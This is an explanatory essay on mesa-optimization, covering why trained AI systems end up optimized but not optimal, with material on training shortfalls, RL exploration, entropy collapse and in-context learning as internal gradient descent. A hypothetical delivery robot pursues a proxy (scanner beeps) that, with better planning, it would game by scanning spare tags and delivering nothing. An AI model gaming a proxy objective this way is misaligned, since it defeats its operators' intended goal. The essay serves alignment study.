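# Optimized but not optimal: why AI systems trained to optimize may settle for less than the best outcome

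## What does it mean for a trained system to be optimized but not optimal?

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend, a *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that runs a search of its own. It compares possible actions, plans or answers and picks those that score high on some criterion inside the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term. Training searches for a good model, and the model then searches for good actions. Either search can end short of the best result, so a system can be entirely the product of optimization and still not be optimal. Predicting its behaviour requires knowing how far short it falls, and by what measure.

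Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training measures how well the network does on examples or in a simulated environment, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeats this many times. The usual method is gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and the score it improves the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the base objective is the reward. In other kinds of training, it is usually the negative of the loss, a measure of error. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

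An optimized policy need not involve search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, because its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a network trained to label photographs generally does no search of its own. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search either, since simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess has too many varied positions for stored responses, so strong chess programs look ahead through possible moves, using search that programmers wrote by hand. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that training might produce something similar in a network without anyone programming it, since search adapts immediately to situations that never came up in training and takes less room to encode than a separate response for every case. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this can happen even without reinforcement learning, whenever gradient descent trains a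 flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word.

The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that such a model uses in its own search. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training, rather than one a programmer specified. It has to agree with the base objective only on the training data.

As Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the "mesa" in "mesa-optimizer" serves as the opposite of "meta". The term does not refer to an optimizer stuck on a plateau. A meta-optimizer, such as a program that tunes the settings of gradient descent, sits one level above the training process, and a mesa-optimizer sits one level below, in the model that training produces. Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, in *Mesa-Optimization*, record the older names "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to drop "daemon" because it made the mesa-optimizer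 sound like a person. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, rather than a small agent inside it.

### The two-level formula

Hubinger and colleagues condensed the relation between the two searches into a pair of expressions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

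Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi$ for a policy, $O_{\text{base}}$ and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ for the two objectives, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the situations that may come up. "Arg max" means the choice that makes the following quantity largest.

In the right-hand expression, the parameters determine a mesa-objective, and the model adopts the policy that maximizes it. The left-hand expression describes training, which selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that score only through behaviour, so two models with different mesa-objectives but identical behaviour on the training data get the same score.

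Hubinger and colleagues introduced the right-hand arg max as an idealization, assuming that the model computes an optimal policy for its own objective. This assumption is convenient for studying whether the model has the right goal, because it leaves the goal as the only thing that can go wrong. No real system meets it on hard problems. A chess program, for example, picks the best of the moves it had time to examine, which is seldom the provably best move.

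Without the assumption, the policy $\pi_\theta$ is whatever the model's search finds with the computation and information available. The parameters determine both what the model searches for and how well it searches, and training can raise the base score by changing either. The left-hand arg max is also unrealistic, since gradient descent does not examine every setting of the parameters.

### Four comparisons

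Calling a system "not optimal" means little without saying what it is being compared with. The example here is a hypothetical delivery robot, and all its scores are invented. The robot starts each day in an office building with 100 parcels, and its base objective is the number that reach the right recipient. Every door has an electronic tag, and the robot's scanner beeps when a tag matches the label on a parcel. Training gave the robot a planner whose mesa-objective is the number of beeps. On a typical day in the training building, it delivers 80 parcels and collects 80 beeps.

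This robot can be compared with the best model that the same training procedure could have found. A luckier run, from different random starting parameters, would have produced a robot that delivers 88 parcels, so the *training shortfall* is 8. Some other setting of the same network might deliver 95 but be unreachable through any series of small improvements. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, distinguishes the best solution a search visited, the best it could have reached, and the best in the whole space. The gap between the first and the third is the sum of the two smaller gaps, here 8 and 7. Because a search with random steps may have a tiny chance of arriving almost anywhere, Shu also defines a stricter version of "could have reached" that requires a minimum probability.

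A different comparison holds the goal fixed and measures how well the robot plans for it. The building's basement has a cabinet of spare tags, one for every door. A robot that went there could scan all its parcels against the spares and collect 100 beeps. The planner examines only routes past the doors named on the labels, so it never evaluates this plan, and its *search shortfall* is 20 beeps. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that we can judge a planning system by how good its chosen option is according to its own model of the world, or by what happens when it acts. The robot's shortfall could arise because its map lacks the basement, even if it searches that map perfectly, or because the map is complete but the search is too brief.

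The system also has a *goal mismatch*, because it maximizes beeps instead of deliveries. On ordinary days the two go together, so if an engineer swapped in the base objective and kept the same limited planner, the system would still make 80 deliveries. With a perfect planner, the version that maximizes deliveries delivers 100 parcels, while the version that maximizes beeps goes to the basement and delivers none. The number of deliveries lost to a goal mismatch therefore depends on how strong the search is.

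Finally, the robot's owner moves it to a hospital, where the corridors are longer and the tags hang between neighbouring doors. With the same parameters, the robot now delivers 55 parcels, an *environment gap* of 25. The score does not show whether the robot plans worse in unfamiliar corridors or whether beeps no longer correspond to deliveries. Hubinger's example on AXRP has the same structure. A model trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may fail to solve the larger mazes, or it may navigate them very competently but go to the arrow instead of the exit.

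Adding these figures up would be misleading, even if parcels and beeps could be converted to a common unit, because closing one gap can open another. If an upgrade lets the planner find the basement, the search shortfall falls from 20 beeps to zero, but the base score also falls, from 80 parcels to zero. The robot had been useful partly because it planned badly, a condition that Hubinger and colleagues call *suboptimality alignment*.

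Errors can be added when they are all measured on the same scale and against the same target. Shu's two parts add because both are differences in a single cost. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits a model's error into squared bias, from consistent mistakes, and variance, from inconsistency between runs. It then divides the bias into how far the model's average behaviour deviates from the training objective and how far that objective deviates from what its designers intended. These terms all measure distance from an intended answer. A search shortfall measures distance from the best plan by the model's own criterion, and if that criterion is wrong, getting closer to that plan may take the model further from the intended answer.

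### The argument for adequacy

The claim at issue is that a mesa-optimizer will usually be good enough for the environment that shaped it, and not ideal for it. Written out as an argument:

1. Training improves a model by local steps.
2. Training stops pressing once the score no longer distinguishes good from better.
3. The model's own search has limited computation and information.
4. So one should expect an adequate system, not an ideal one.

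Hubinger and colleagues give reasons for each premise, mostly while arguing for other things. On the first, they observe that almost every training method in use changes a model a little at a time. Training can therefore fail to reach an excellent algorithm because the algorithms close to it are worse, and a search procedure may need many of its parts in place before any of them helps. On the second, a model only has to score well on the base objective over the training data. If a better planner and a worse one deliver the same parcels in training, the score does not favor the better one. Rohin Shah made the general point, in a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem*, that various properties of a training set-up make a model more or less likely to learn heuristics or proxies for a task instead of the optimal thing. The third premise is hardly controversial, since any model has limited computing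 power when it runs.

The first two premises concern the training shortfall, and the third concerns the search shortfall. None of them shows that the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, which needs a separate argument. A robot that performs adequately in its training building may perform very badly in the hospital.

The premises also make the conclusion likely rather than certain. Small steps sometimes lead to the best solution, and a score can keep separating good from better throughout training, as it may when a game-playing system trains against ever stronger copies of itself. The third premise, that computation is limited, supports less than it seems to. A planner with a tenth of a second cannot match one with unlimited time, but it might still make the best possible use of that tenth of a second. It would then be at its *bounded optimum*, the best a system can do with the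 computation and memory it has when it acts. Limits on computation are a reason to expect a model to fall short of the *global optimum*, the best solution in the whole space, but not to think that it wastes the resources it has. Support for that claim has to come from the first two premises.

The argument also doesn't establish how far short of optimal a trained system will fall. A robot that delivers 99 parcels out of 100 fits the conclusion as well as one that delivers 60, though for most practical purposes the two are very different. Telling them apart requires evidence about particular systems.

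### Does an optimizer have to search?

Researchers disagree about whether internal search belongs in the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues include it, counting a system as an optimizer only if it searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its internal structure, not on how impressive its behaviour is.

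On AXRP, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a behavioural definition ought to be easier to reason with, because gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger replied that a model that searches and a bundle of heuristics can behave identically in training, as can a model that heads for the exit and one that heads for the green arrow. These models behave differently only in new situations. Which of them training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies that favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others with equal scores. Asking whether those biases favour optimizers requires knowing what an optimizer looks like internally.

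Demski finds the 2019 definition too narrow. It covers what Demski calls *selection*, in which a process tries many candidates, evaluates them and outputs one. It leaves out *control*, in which a system gets a single path through the world and every decision along the way counts. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a heat-seeking missile. The missile can track its target using a model of the world and explicit formulae without doing any search, in which case it has no goal under the 2019 definition. A chess program does both selection and control, since it plays one game and searches at every move.

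In the later *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that the most useful definition does not require explicit search. There is no obvious place to draw a line in the gradual progression from brute-force search to heuristic search, then to methods such as Newton's that exploit the structure of a problem, then to direct calculation, decision trees and finally lookup tables. If two systems steer equally well toward a bad outcome, it hardly matters which of these methods they use. The strict definition is hard to apply even to people, who usually weigh only a handful of alternatives and in whose brains nobody has located an explicit objective function. Richard Ngo objected that the broad definition includes any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally "myopic", but admitted to being unsure how to define that.

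The choice affects what counts as an example. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It presents the network as a mesa-optimizer and describes whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal as an open question. Hägele and colleagues maintain that large language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning and need further training to act like optimizers.

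The most useful definition here is a middle one, in which a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches among options and picks those that score high on an internal criterion. The criterion need not be a separate, readable function, and the search may rely heavily on learned shortcuts. Thermostats and lookup tables do not qualify, however well they perform. The definition requires search because the third premise is about search, and a lookup table has no plan that more computation would have improved. "Policy" is the safer word for a system whose internals nobody has examined. The first two premises still apply to such a system, because gradient descent proceeds by small steps guided by a score, whether or not a search ever forms inside the model.

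## Why might training stop before it finds the best system?

Gradient descent may miss a much better network because no series of small improvements leads to it. Or such a series may exist, but progress along it is so slow that the engineers end the run first. Both cases appear as a flat line on a chart of the score, although more training would help only in the second.

### Algorithms that small steps do not reach

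Hubinger and colleagues use the word *reachability* for how hard it is for a training process to find a particular learned algorithm. When training works by small steps, an algorithm is reachable if some path leads to it from the starting parameters and the score rises almost all the way. The path can include shallow dips in the score because randomness in training can carry a network across them. Hubinger and colleagues expect that whether networks learn to search will depend largely on how deep a dip the training method can cross. A larger network should help, because it can represent more algorithms.

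They describe a related obstacle, which they call *subprocess interdependence*. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to improve the score given the current values of all the others, so a part that helps only in combination with other parts brings no improvement until those exist. The delivery robot's planner needs a map, a way to estimate how long a route takes and a way to compare routes. None of these delivers a parcel alone. A reflex such as turning toward the nearest door with a matching number improves the score immediately, so it should develop first.

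In a toy calculation of the delay, the strength of each part starts at 0.01, can rise to 1, and grows at a rate equal to the slope of the score. If the score is the strength of a single part, that part reaches full strength in about 1 unit of time. If the score is the product of several strengths, the slope for each part is the product of the others, which is tiny at first. Two parts then need 4.6 units, three need 99, and four need about 5,000. With four parts, the strengths stay below 0.1 and the score below 0.0001 for the first 99% of that time, and nearly all of the increase in the score comes in the last 1%.

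The score slopes upward throughout this example, so the network keeps improving, though slowly. A small amount of *weight decay*, a pull on every parameter toward zero that many training methods include, is enough to make it stick. In the four-part case, a pull of only 0.0001 times each part's strength cancels the gain from the other three at the start, so the planner never develops.

Real networks can stop improving for a long time and then improve suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known case, *grokking*, which Power and colleagues found in small networks learning modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. The networks first memorized the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After many more passes through the data, they abruptly began to answer new examples perfectly. Anyone who had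 stopped training before then would have concluded that the networks could not generalize.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect a system to become competent at pursuing a proxy before it acquires the right goal, if it ever does, because of the order in which its parts develop. A robot that pursues beeps has to model how its movements lead to beeps. If beeps are the practical route to deliveries, a robot that pursues deliveries needs the same model and a second one, of how beeps relate to deliveries, that is useless without the first. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into such parts.

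### Do large networks have bad local optima?

Many researchers once distrusted neural networks because the loss landscape has many valleys, and gradient descent might settle in a poor one. In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues argued that this fear came from picturing the landscape in too few dimensions. A flat point is a local minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If each direction had an even chance of curving up or down, a flat point in 100 dimensions would be a minimum about once in $10^{30}$ cases. Most flat points would be saddles, where the loss still falls in at least one direction. A year later, Choromanska and colleagues used a model from the physics of disordered magnets to argue that most local minima of a large network have nearly the lowest possible loss.

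The coin-flip picture is a simplification, and the magnet model relied on independence assumptions that real networks violate. Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that networks with purely linear units have no bad local minima, but such networks can compute only linear functions. In 2018, Safran and Shamir showed that bad minima are common in small two-layer networks with ordinary nonlinear units, though adding a few spare units made them much rarer. Du and colleagues, among others, then proved that gradient descent drives the training error to zero in sufficiently wide networks, but the proofs required networks far wider than anyone builds. A network with plenty of spare capacity can usually fit a fixed set of examples, but this is a rule of thumb that has been only partly proved.

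Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples. The model's own behaviour generates the data, so a strategy it never tries contributes nothing to the gradient. In *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024) compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning geometrically. If someone knew the optimal policy, supervised learning could move the model straight toward it. A reinforcement learner has to discover that policy, so it takes an indirect route, and they measure its inefficiency as the length of that route divided by the direct distance. They found that some updates move the policy further from the optimum.

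### When the model rarely tries the better strategy

Suppose the delivery robot can go floor by floor, which delivers 80% of its parcels and earns a reward of 0.8, or first sort the parcels by corridor, which delivers all of them and earns 1.0. It currently sorts first with probability $p = 0.001$.

A network usually sets such a probability through a *logit* $z$, here the difference between its internal scores for the two strategies, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward and its slope are

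$$J = 0.8 + 0.2\,p, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

The slope is about 0.0002 at $p = 0.001$ and 0.05 at $p = 0.5$, which is 250 times steeper. With a step size of 1 and perfect knowledge of the slope, the robot needs about 5,000 steps to reach $p = 0.5$, but only about 66 more to reach 0.9.

In practice the robot has to estimate the slope from attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has about a 6% chance ($1 - 0.999^{64}$) of including one that sorts. In the other 94% of batches, every attempt goes floor by floor and earns 0.8. Common training methods score each attempt relative to its batch's average, so these batches don't change the robot's behavior. If the engineers collected about 3,000 attempts per batch, 95% of batches would include sorting. Progress would be steadier, but the average slope would still be 0.0002.

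Supervised learning from the same starting point is much easier. If an instructor demonstrates sorting and training raises the log-probability of that choice, the slope is $1-p$, or 0.999, which is about 5,000 times the slope in reinforcement learning.

In this example, the slope of the reward is positive at every $p$ between 0 and 1, so there is no local optimum for training to get stuck in. Even if the optimistic view of loss landscapes is entirely correct, the robot would still go floor by floor for as long as anyone was willing to pay for the training.

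The reward can also be the same for a good strategy and a better one. Suppose the engineers switch to a pass/fail test that gives 1 for delivering at least 75 of the 100 parcels and 0 otherwise. Both strategies now earn 1, so the 0.2 in the formula becomes zero, and so does the slope, however often the robot tries sorting. If the engineers set the threshold at 90 instead, only sorting passes, and the slope at $p = 0.001$ is five times what it was under the graded reward. But a robot that still sorts clumsily gets 0 for every attempt, even as it improves from 60 parcels to 85.

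A pass/fail test still rewards reliability. A strategy that passes on 80% of days earns less on average than one that passes every day, so the reward can keep rising until every attempt passes. After that, the test provides no incentive to deliver 100 parcels rather than 75. Similarly, a mathematics test that checks only the final answer rewards a clumsy argument as much as a good one.

### Two theorems about local search over policies

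Scherrer and Geist (2018), in *Policy Search*, proved a result that they themselves called surprising: under certain conditions, any local optimum of a policy search comes with a guarantee relative to the best policy overall. Suppose that a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, and that a policy is a local optimum within a set of policies $\Pi$, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Then

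$$\text{shortfall} \ \le\ C\left(\frac{G}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The shortfall is how much less total reward the policy can expect than the best policy overall, averaged over the starting states that matter to the user. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there. The term $G$ measures how far policies in the set can fall short of making the best one-step improvement in every state. If the set is rich enough for $G$ to be zero and training can start in any state, then every exact local optimum has zero shortfall and is therefore a global optimum.

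The conditions are demanding. The set $\Pi$ must be convex, meaning that if it contains two policies, it also contains any policy that mixes their action probabilities in fixed proportions. A table with a separate entry for every state satisfies this condition, but a neural network of fixed size generally does not. Training must also start, at least sometimes, in every state that the optimal policy visits. Otherwise the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is lost. Scherrer and Geist suggest starting episodes in states that a good policy is likely to reach, which an expert can often identify without knowing the policy itself. For the robot, that could mean starting some days with the parcels already sorted.

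Even when all the conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy has a value above 100. If the worst ratio $C$ is 10 and $G$ is just 0.001, the bound on the shortfall is 100, which every policy satisfies.

The theorem also defines a local optimum by mixing in a little of another policy, rather than by making small changes to the parameters. Mixing a little of "always sort" into the robot's policy raises the reward at a rate of about 0.2, even though the slope in the logit is 0.0002. The robot is therefore far from a local optimum by this definition, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. A flat training chart does not show that a system has reached a local optimum in this sense.

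Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* that an algorithm that changes one decision at a time can need exponentially many updates to reach even a local optimum. They consider a task with $T$ decisions in a row and two options at each, so a policy is a string of $T$ zeros and ones. At each update, the algorithm can look up the exact cost of every policy that differs from the current one in a single decision, and move to the one with the lowest cost. For some cost functions, any such algorithm needs a number of updates proportional to $2^T$ to reach a local optimum, which is on the order of a billion at $T = 30$. In these cases, the algorithm has to follow a path of falling costs that winds through a large share of all the strings.

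This is a worst case. If a system is scored by its number of wrong decisions, the algorithm can correct them one by one and finish in at most $T$ updates, and Chang and colleagues point out that their construction does not apply there. Gradient descent also changes many decisions at once. In their experiment on analysing the grammar of sentences, a related method attached 90.5% of words correctly when it learned with help from an optimal teacher, and 89.4% with a teacher that chose arbitrary legal moves. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that local search finishes quickly, but ordinary problems may be much easier.

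### Reinforcement learning in language models

The exploration problem appears on a large scale when developers train language models to reason. Developers usually start with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text. The model writes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

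At each point in an attempt, the model chooses a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The *entropy* of this choice measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible tokens. A 90/10 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33, and a 99/1 split has 0.06. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless the developers intervene, and that performance levels off as entropy approaches zero. They trained eleven openly available models from four families with three algorithms. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. Performance $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted the curve $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, which implies a maximum performance of $b - a$, when entropy reaches zero.

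Training can stop too early because it mostly reinforces choices the model already favors. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary of this work in a training library's documentation, reinforcing a likely token that did better than average lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. Most successes come from likely tokens, so entropy keeps falling and the rare alternatives become rarer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records the same loop in a single run, in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

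This ceiling comes from the training method, though, not the model. Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the tokens that contribute most to the collapse. The better of their two methods raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 under ordinary training to 52.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 38.6 to 40.6. Ordinary training had therefore stopped at least 6.4 points below what the larger model could reach. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise reports better test results with a stronger entropy bonus.

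Entropy is only a rough guide to how much more a model can improve. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) disputes an assumption behind Cui and colleagues' estimates of entropy change, and argues that the restraint they impose during training may penalize tokens that help exploration. Too much entropy is also harmful, because the noise obscures the learning signal. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that a popular fix called Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse, but performance still stalled later.

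### Does training reach beyond the base model?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this kind of training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

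Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

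They also compared six training algorithms by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On problems like those in training, the gap ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's entropy recovered only part of the lost coverage, so the collapse of entropy explains only part of the loss. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did extend coverage. This fits the delivery robot calculation, where a demonstration gives a steep slope toward a strategy that the learner almost never tries.

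Despite the narrowing, the model improved on the base objective, which here is roughly pass@1. The narrowing becomes a problem later, because further training cannot reinforce an approach that the model no longer produces. Yue and colleagues studied models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the result.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *ProRL* by training for much longer. They report that their models beat the base models across a wide range of $k$, including on tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were larger on tasks where the base model started out weaker, and they depended strongly on how long training lasted. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains from this method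 shrank, and performance then stagnated or even declined. It proposes fixing this with more attempts per problem, which corresponds to giving the robot larger batches.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using programming puzzles in an invented language so that no solution could have been in the model's training text. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with a pass/fail reward didn't help, because every attempt scored zero. Giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions.

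Sun and colleagues combined the two, using partial credit as a warm-up and then switching to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, or some 350,000 attempts at 768 per step, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The base model had no successes in 12,800 test attempts, which suggests that its success rate was below about one in 4,000 but does not prove that it was zero. Training may have amplified an extremely rare success or assembled something new. The difference is small in practice, because either way training reached a strategy that the base model would not have found in any realistic number of attempts. However, in a related set of tasks, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems but did poorly on problems that called for a qualitatively different kind of solution.

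These results conflict less than they seem to. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that plain pass/fail training tends to stay within the base model's range because it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, and those are the problems where the model most needs a new approach. It concludes that such training needs some outside structure before the reward becomes informative, and proposes ordering the problems into a curriculum. The warm-up that Sun and colleagues used is another such structure. How far training falls short of the best system therefore depends heavily on what developers do to bring better strategies within the model's reach.

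### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Sometimes a network can no longer learn a better strategy even though the data contains it. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) demonstrates this with networks trained on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of images apart. With standard methods, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Over time, many units in the networks had become permanently inactive, which left gradient descent no slope to follow in adjusting them. Regularly resetting a small share of the least useful units kept the networks able to learn.

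Reinforcement learning can have the same problem even on a single task. Nkhumise and colleagues observe that it can be treated as a series of supervised tasks, because the data change whenever the policy does. Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022 that game-playing and robot-control agents could overfit to their earliest experience. When the researchers periodically reset the last layers of the network but kept the stored experience, the agents often performed better.

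Lyle and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, through several separate mechanisms, not only through silent units. They also showed that combining weight decay with a technique that keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale counters much of the loss. Weight decay therefore reduces the shortfall by helping a network stay able to learn, but it can also increase the shortfall by holding back parts that are useful only in combination.

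A stall like the one NVIDIA reported could come from poor exploration, lost plasticity or both. Training a fresh network on the data that the stalled one collected would help show which. If the fresh network does better, the data already contained something that the old network could no longer learn, which points to lost plasticity. If it stalls at the same level, poor exploration is the more likely cause, because the data probably doesn't include a better strategy.

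## Can training succeed completely and still leave a weak optimizer inside?

Training can reach the best parameters available to it and still produce a model that solves its own internal problem badly. Researchers have worked out one such case almost completely, for a small network that predicts sequences. The case comes from the study of *in-context learning*, in which a model adjusts to examples in its input without changing its parameters. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will usually give the French for the fourth. Since the parameters don't change, the learning has to happen in the computation that turns the prompt into a prediction.

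Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proposed that this computation can itself be an optimization. They studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and hypothesized that training one to predict the next item in a sequence creates a second learning procedure inside it. This procedure, the mesa-optimizer, uses gradient descent to fit a small temporary model to the sequence so far, then predicts the next item with that model. The base optimizer adjusts the transformer's parameters over a whole training run, while the mesa-optimizer starts afresh on every sequence and keeps its temporary model in the network's activations.

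### How attention can take a gradient step

Suppose that each item in a sequence is a list of numbers $x_t$, and that a hidden matrix $W$ turns each item into the next, so that $x_{t+1} = W x_t$. A predictor that has seen $t$ items can estimate $W$ by least squares, choosing the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

$$L(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert x_{i+1} - \Phi x_i \rVert^2.$$

If it starts from $\Phi = 0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta/(t-1)$, its prediction is

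$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \frac{\eta}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} x_{i+1}\,(x_i \cdot x_t).$$

This formula compares each earlier item with the current one, then adds up the items that came immediately after the earlier ones, weighting each by how well its predecessor matched. A transformer's *attention* layers work very similarly. They compare a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, then add up the "values" stored at those earlier positions in proportion to the match. *Linear attention* uses the raw matches as weights. Standard attention first applies the softmax function, which makes the weights positive, makes them sum to one and emphasises the largest. With the right parameters, a single layer of linear attention computes the one-step prediction exactly.

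One step is enough only if its size suits the data. In the sequence 2, −2, 2, −2, the rule is to multiply by −1. Each product of neighbours is −4, so one step of size $\eta$ gives an estimate of $-4\eta$, which equals the correct value of −1 when $\eta$ is 1/4. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 follows the same rule, but each product is −1, so the same step size gives an estimate of −0.25 instead of −1.

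### Looking for the optimizer in trained networks

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences and drew a new random matrix for each one, so a network could not do well by memorizing matrices. The evidence is clearest for a single layer of linear attention. Its trained weights had the pattern the gradient-step construction requires, and its error matched that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size and starting point.

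The researchers had to study deeper networks more indirectly. For linear attention networks with several layers, they found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head, instead of 3,200, that reproduced the trained network almost perfectly. They could not easily interpret the formula, so they trained simple linear decoders, called probes, on the activations at each layer. The probes recovered the next item more accurately at deeper layers, as expected if each layer improved an estimate. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, error fell with context length almost exactly as it would for a theoretical optimizer taking three and seven steps, respectively. The researchers had tuned that optimizer for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers.

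The standard transformers also had to build their own training examples, because they received one item at a time. Their first layer learned to copy the previous item alongside the current one, which produces the pairs that regression needs.

Matching weights are stronger evidence than matching error curves or probe results, since two different algorithms can produce the same errors, and a probe shows only that a layer contains certain information. The hypothesis is therefore well supported for deep networks but not established to the same standard. Von Oswald and colleagues call for more work to characterize the phenomenon outside their controlled setting.

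They also gave the trained transformers a new kind of task, a list of separate questions and answers governed by a linear rule. The networks improved as the list grew but did worse than they could have, because they had learned to pair every item with the one after it. They paired each question with its answer, but also each answer with the next, unrelated question. With $n$ examples, $n-1$ of the pairs are spurious. An exact least-squares solver working from the same pairs made similar errors, so more gradient steps would not have helped. The errors came from the problem the network set up, much as beeps stop corresponding to deliveries when the robot moves to the hospital. Placing a tuned separator between examples reduced the error considerably.

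### Why the prediction averages one fifth of the truth

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* whether training would arrive at the gradient-step construction, and how good the result would be. Their model is one layer of linear attention, which receives each item already paired with the previous one. The sequences follow $x_{t+1} = W x_t$, where $W$ is diagonal and each diagonal entry is a complex number of absolute value 1, so multiplying by $W$ rotates each coordinate by a fixed angle without changing its size. There is no noise, so dividing one item by the previous one, coordinate by coordinate, gives $W$ exactly.

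The proof assumes that, at the start of training, every relevant block of the parameter matrices is zero except for two, which equal $a$ and $b$ times the identity matrix. It also needs an assumption about the data, which holds if the coordinates of the sequences' starting values are independent, share one distribution with mean zero, and have finite moments. Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps on the loss averaged over all possible sequences, so a poor step size or a shortage of data can't explain the outcome.

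Under these assumptions, the gradient for every parameter other than $a$ and $b$ stays at zero. Training only has to find the right product $ab$, which acts as the step size $\eta$ of the internal optimizer. A product of two factors can be slow to train from small initial values, like the two-part planner earlier, but Zheng and colleagues prove that training reaches the global minimum of this two-parameter problem. The trained model then estimates $W$ by taking exactly one gradient step from zero on the least-squares problem.

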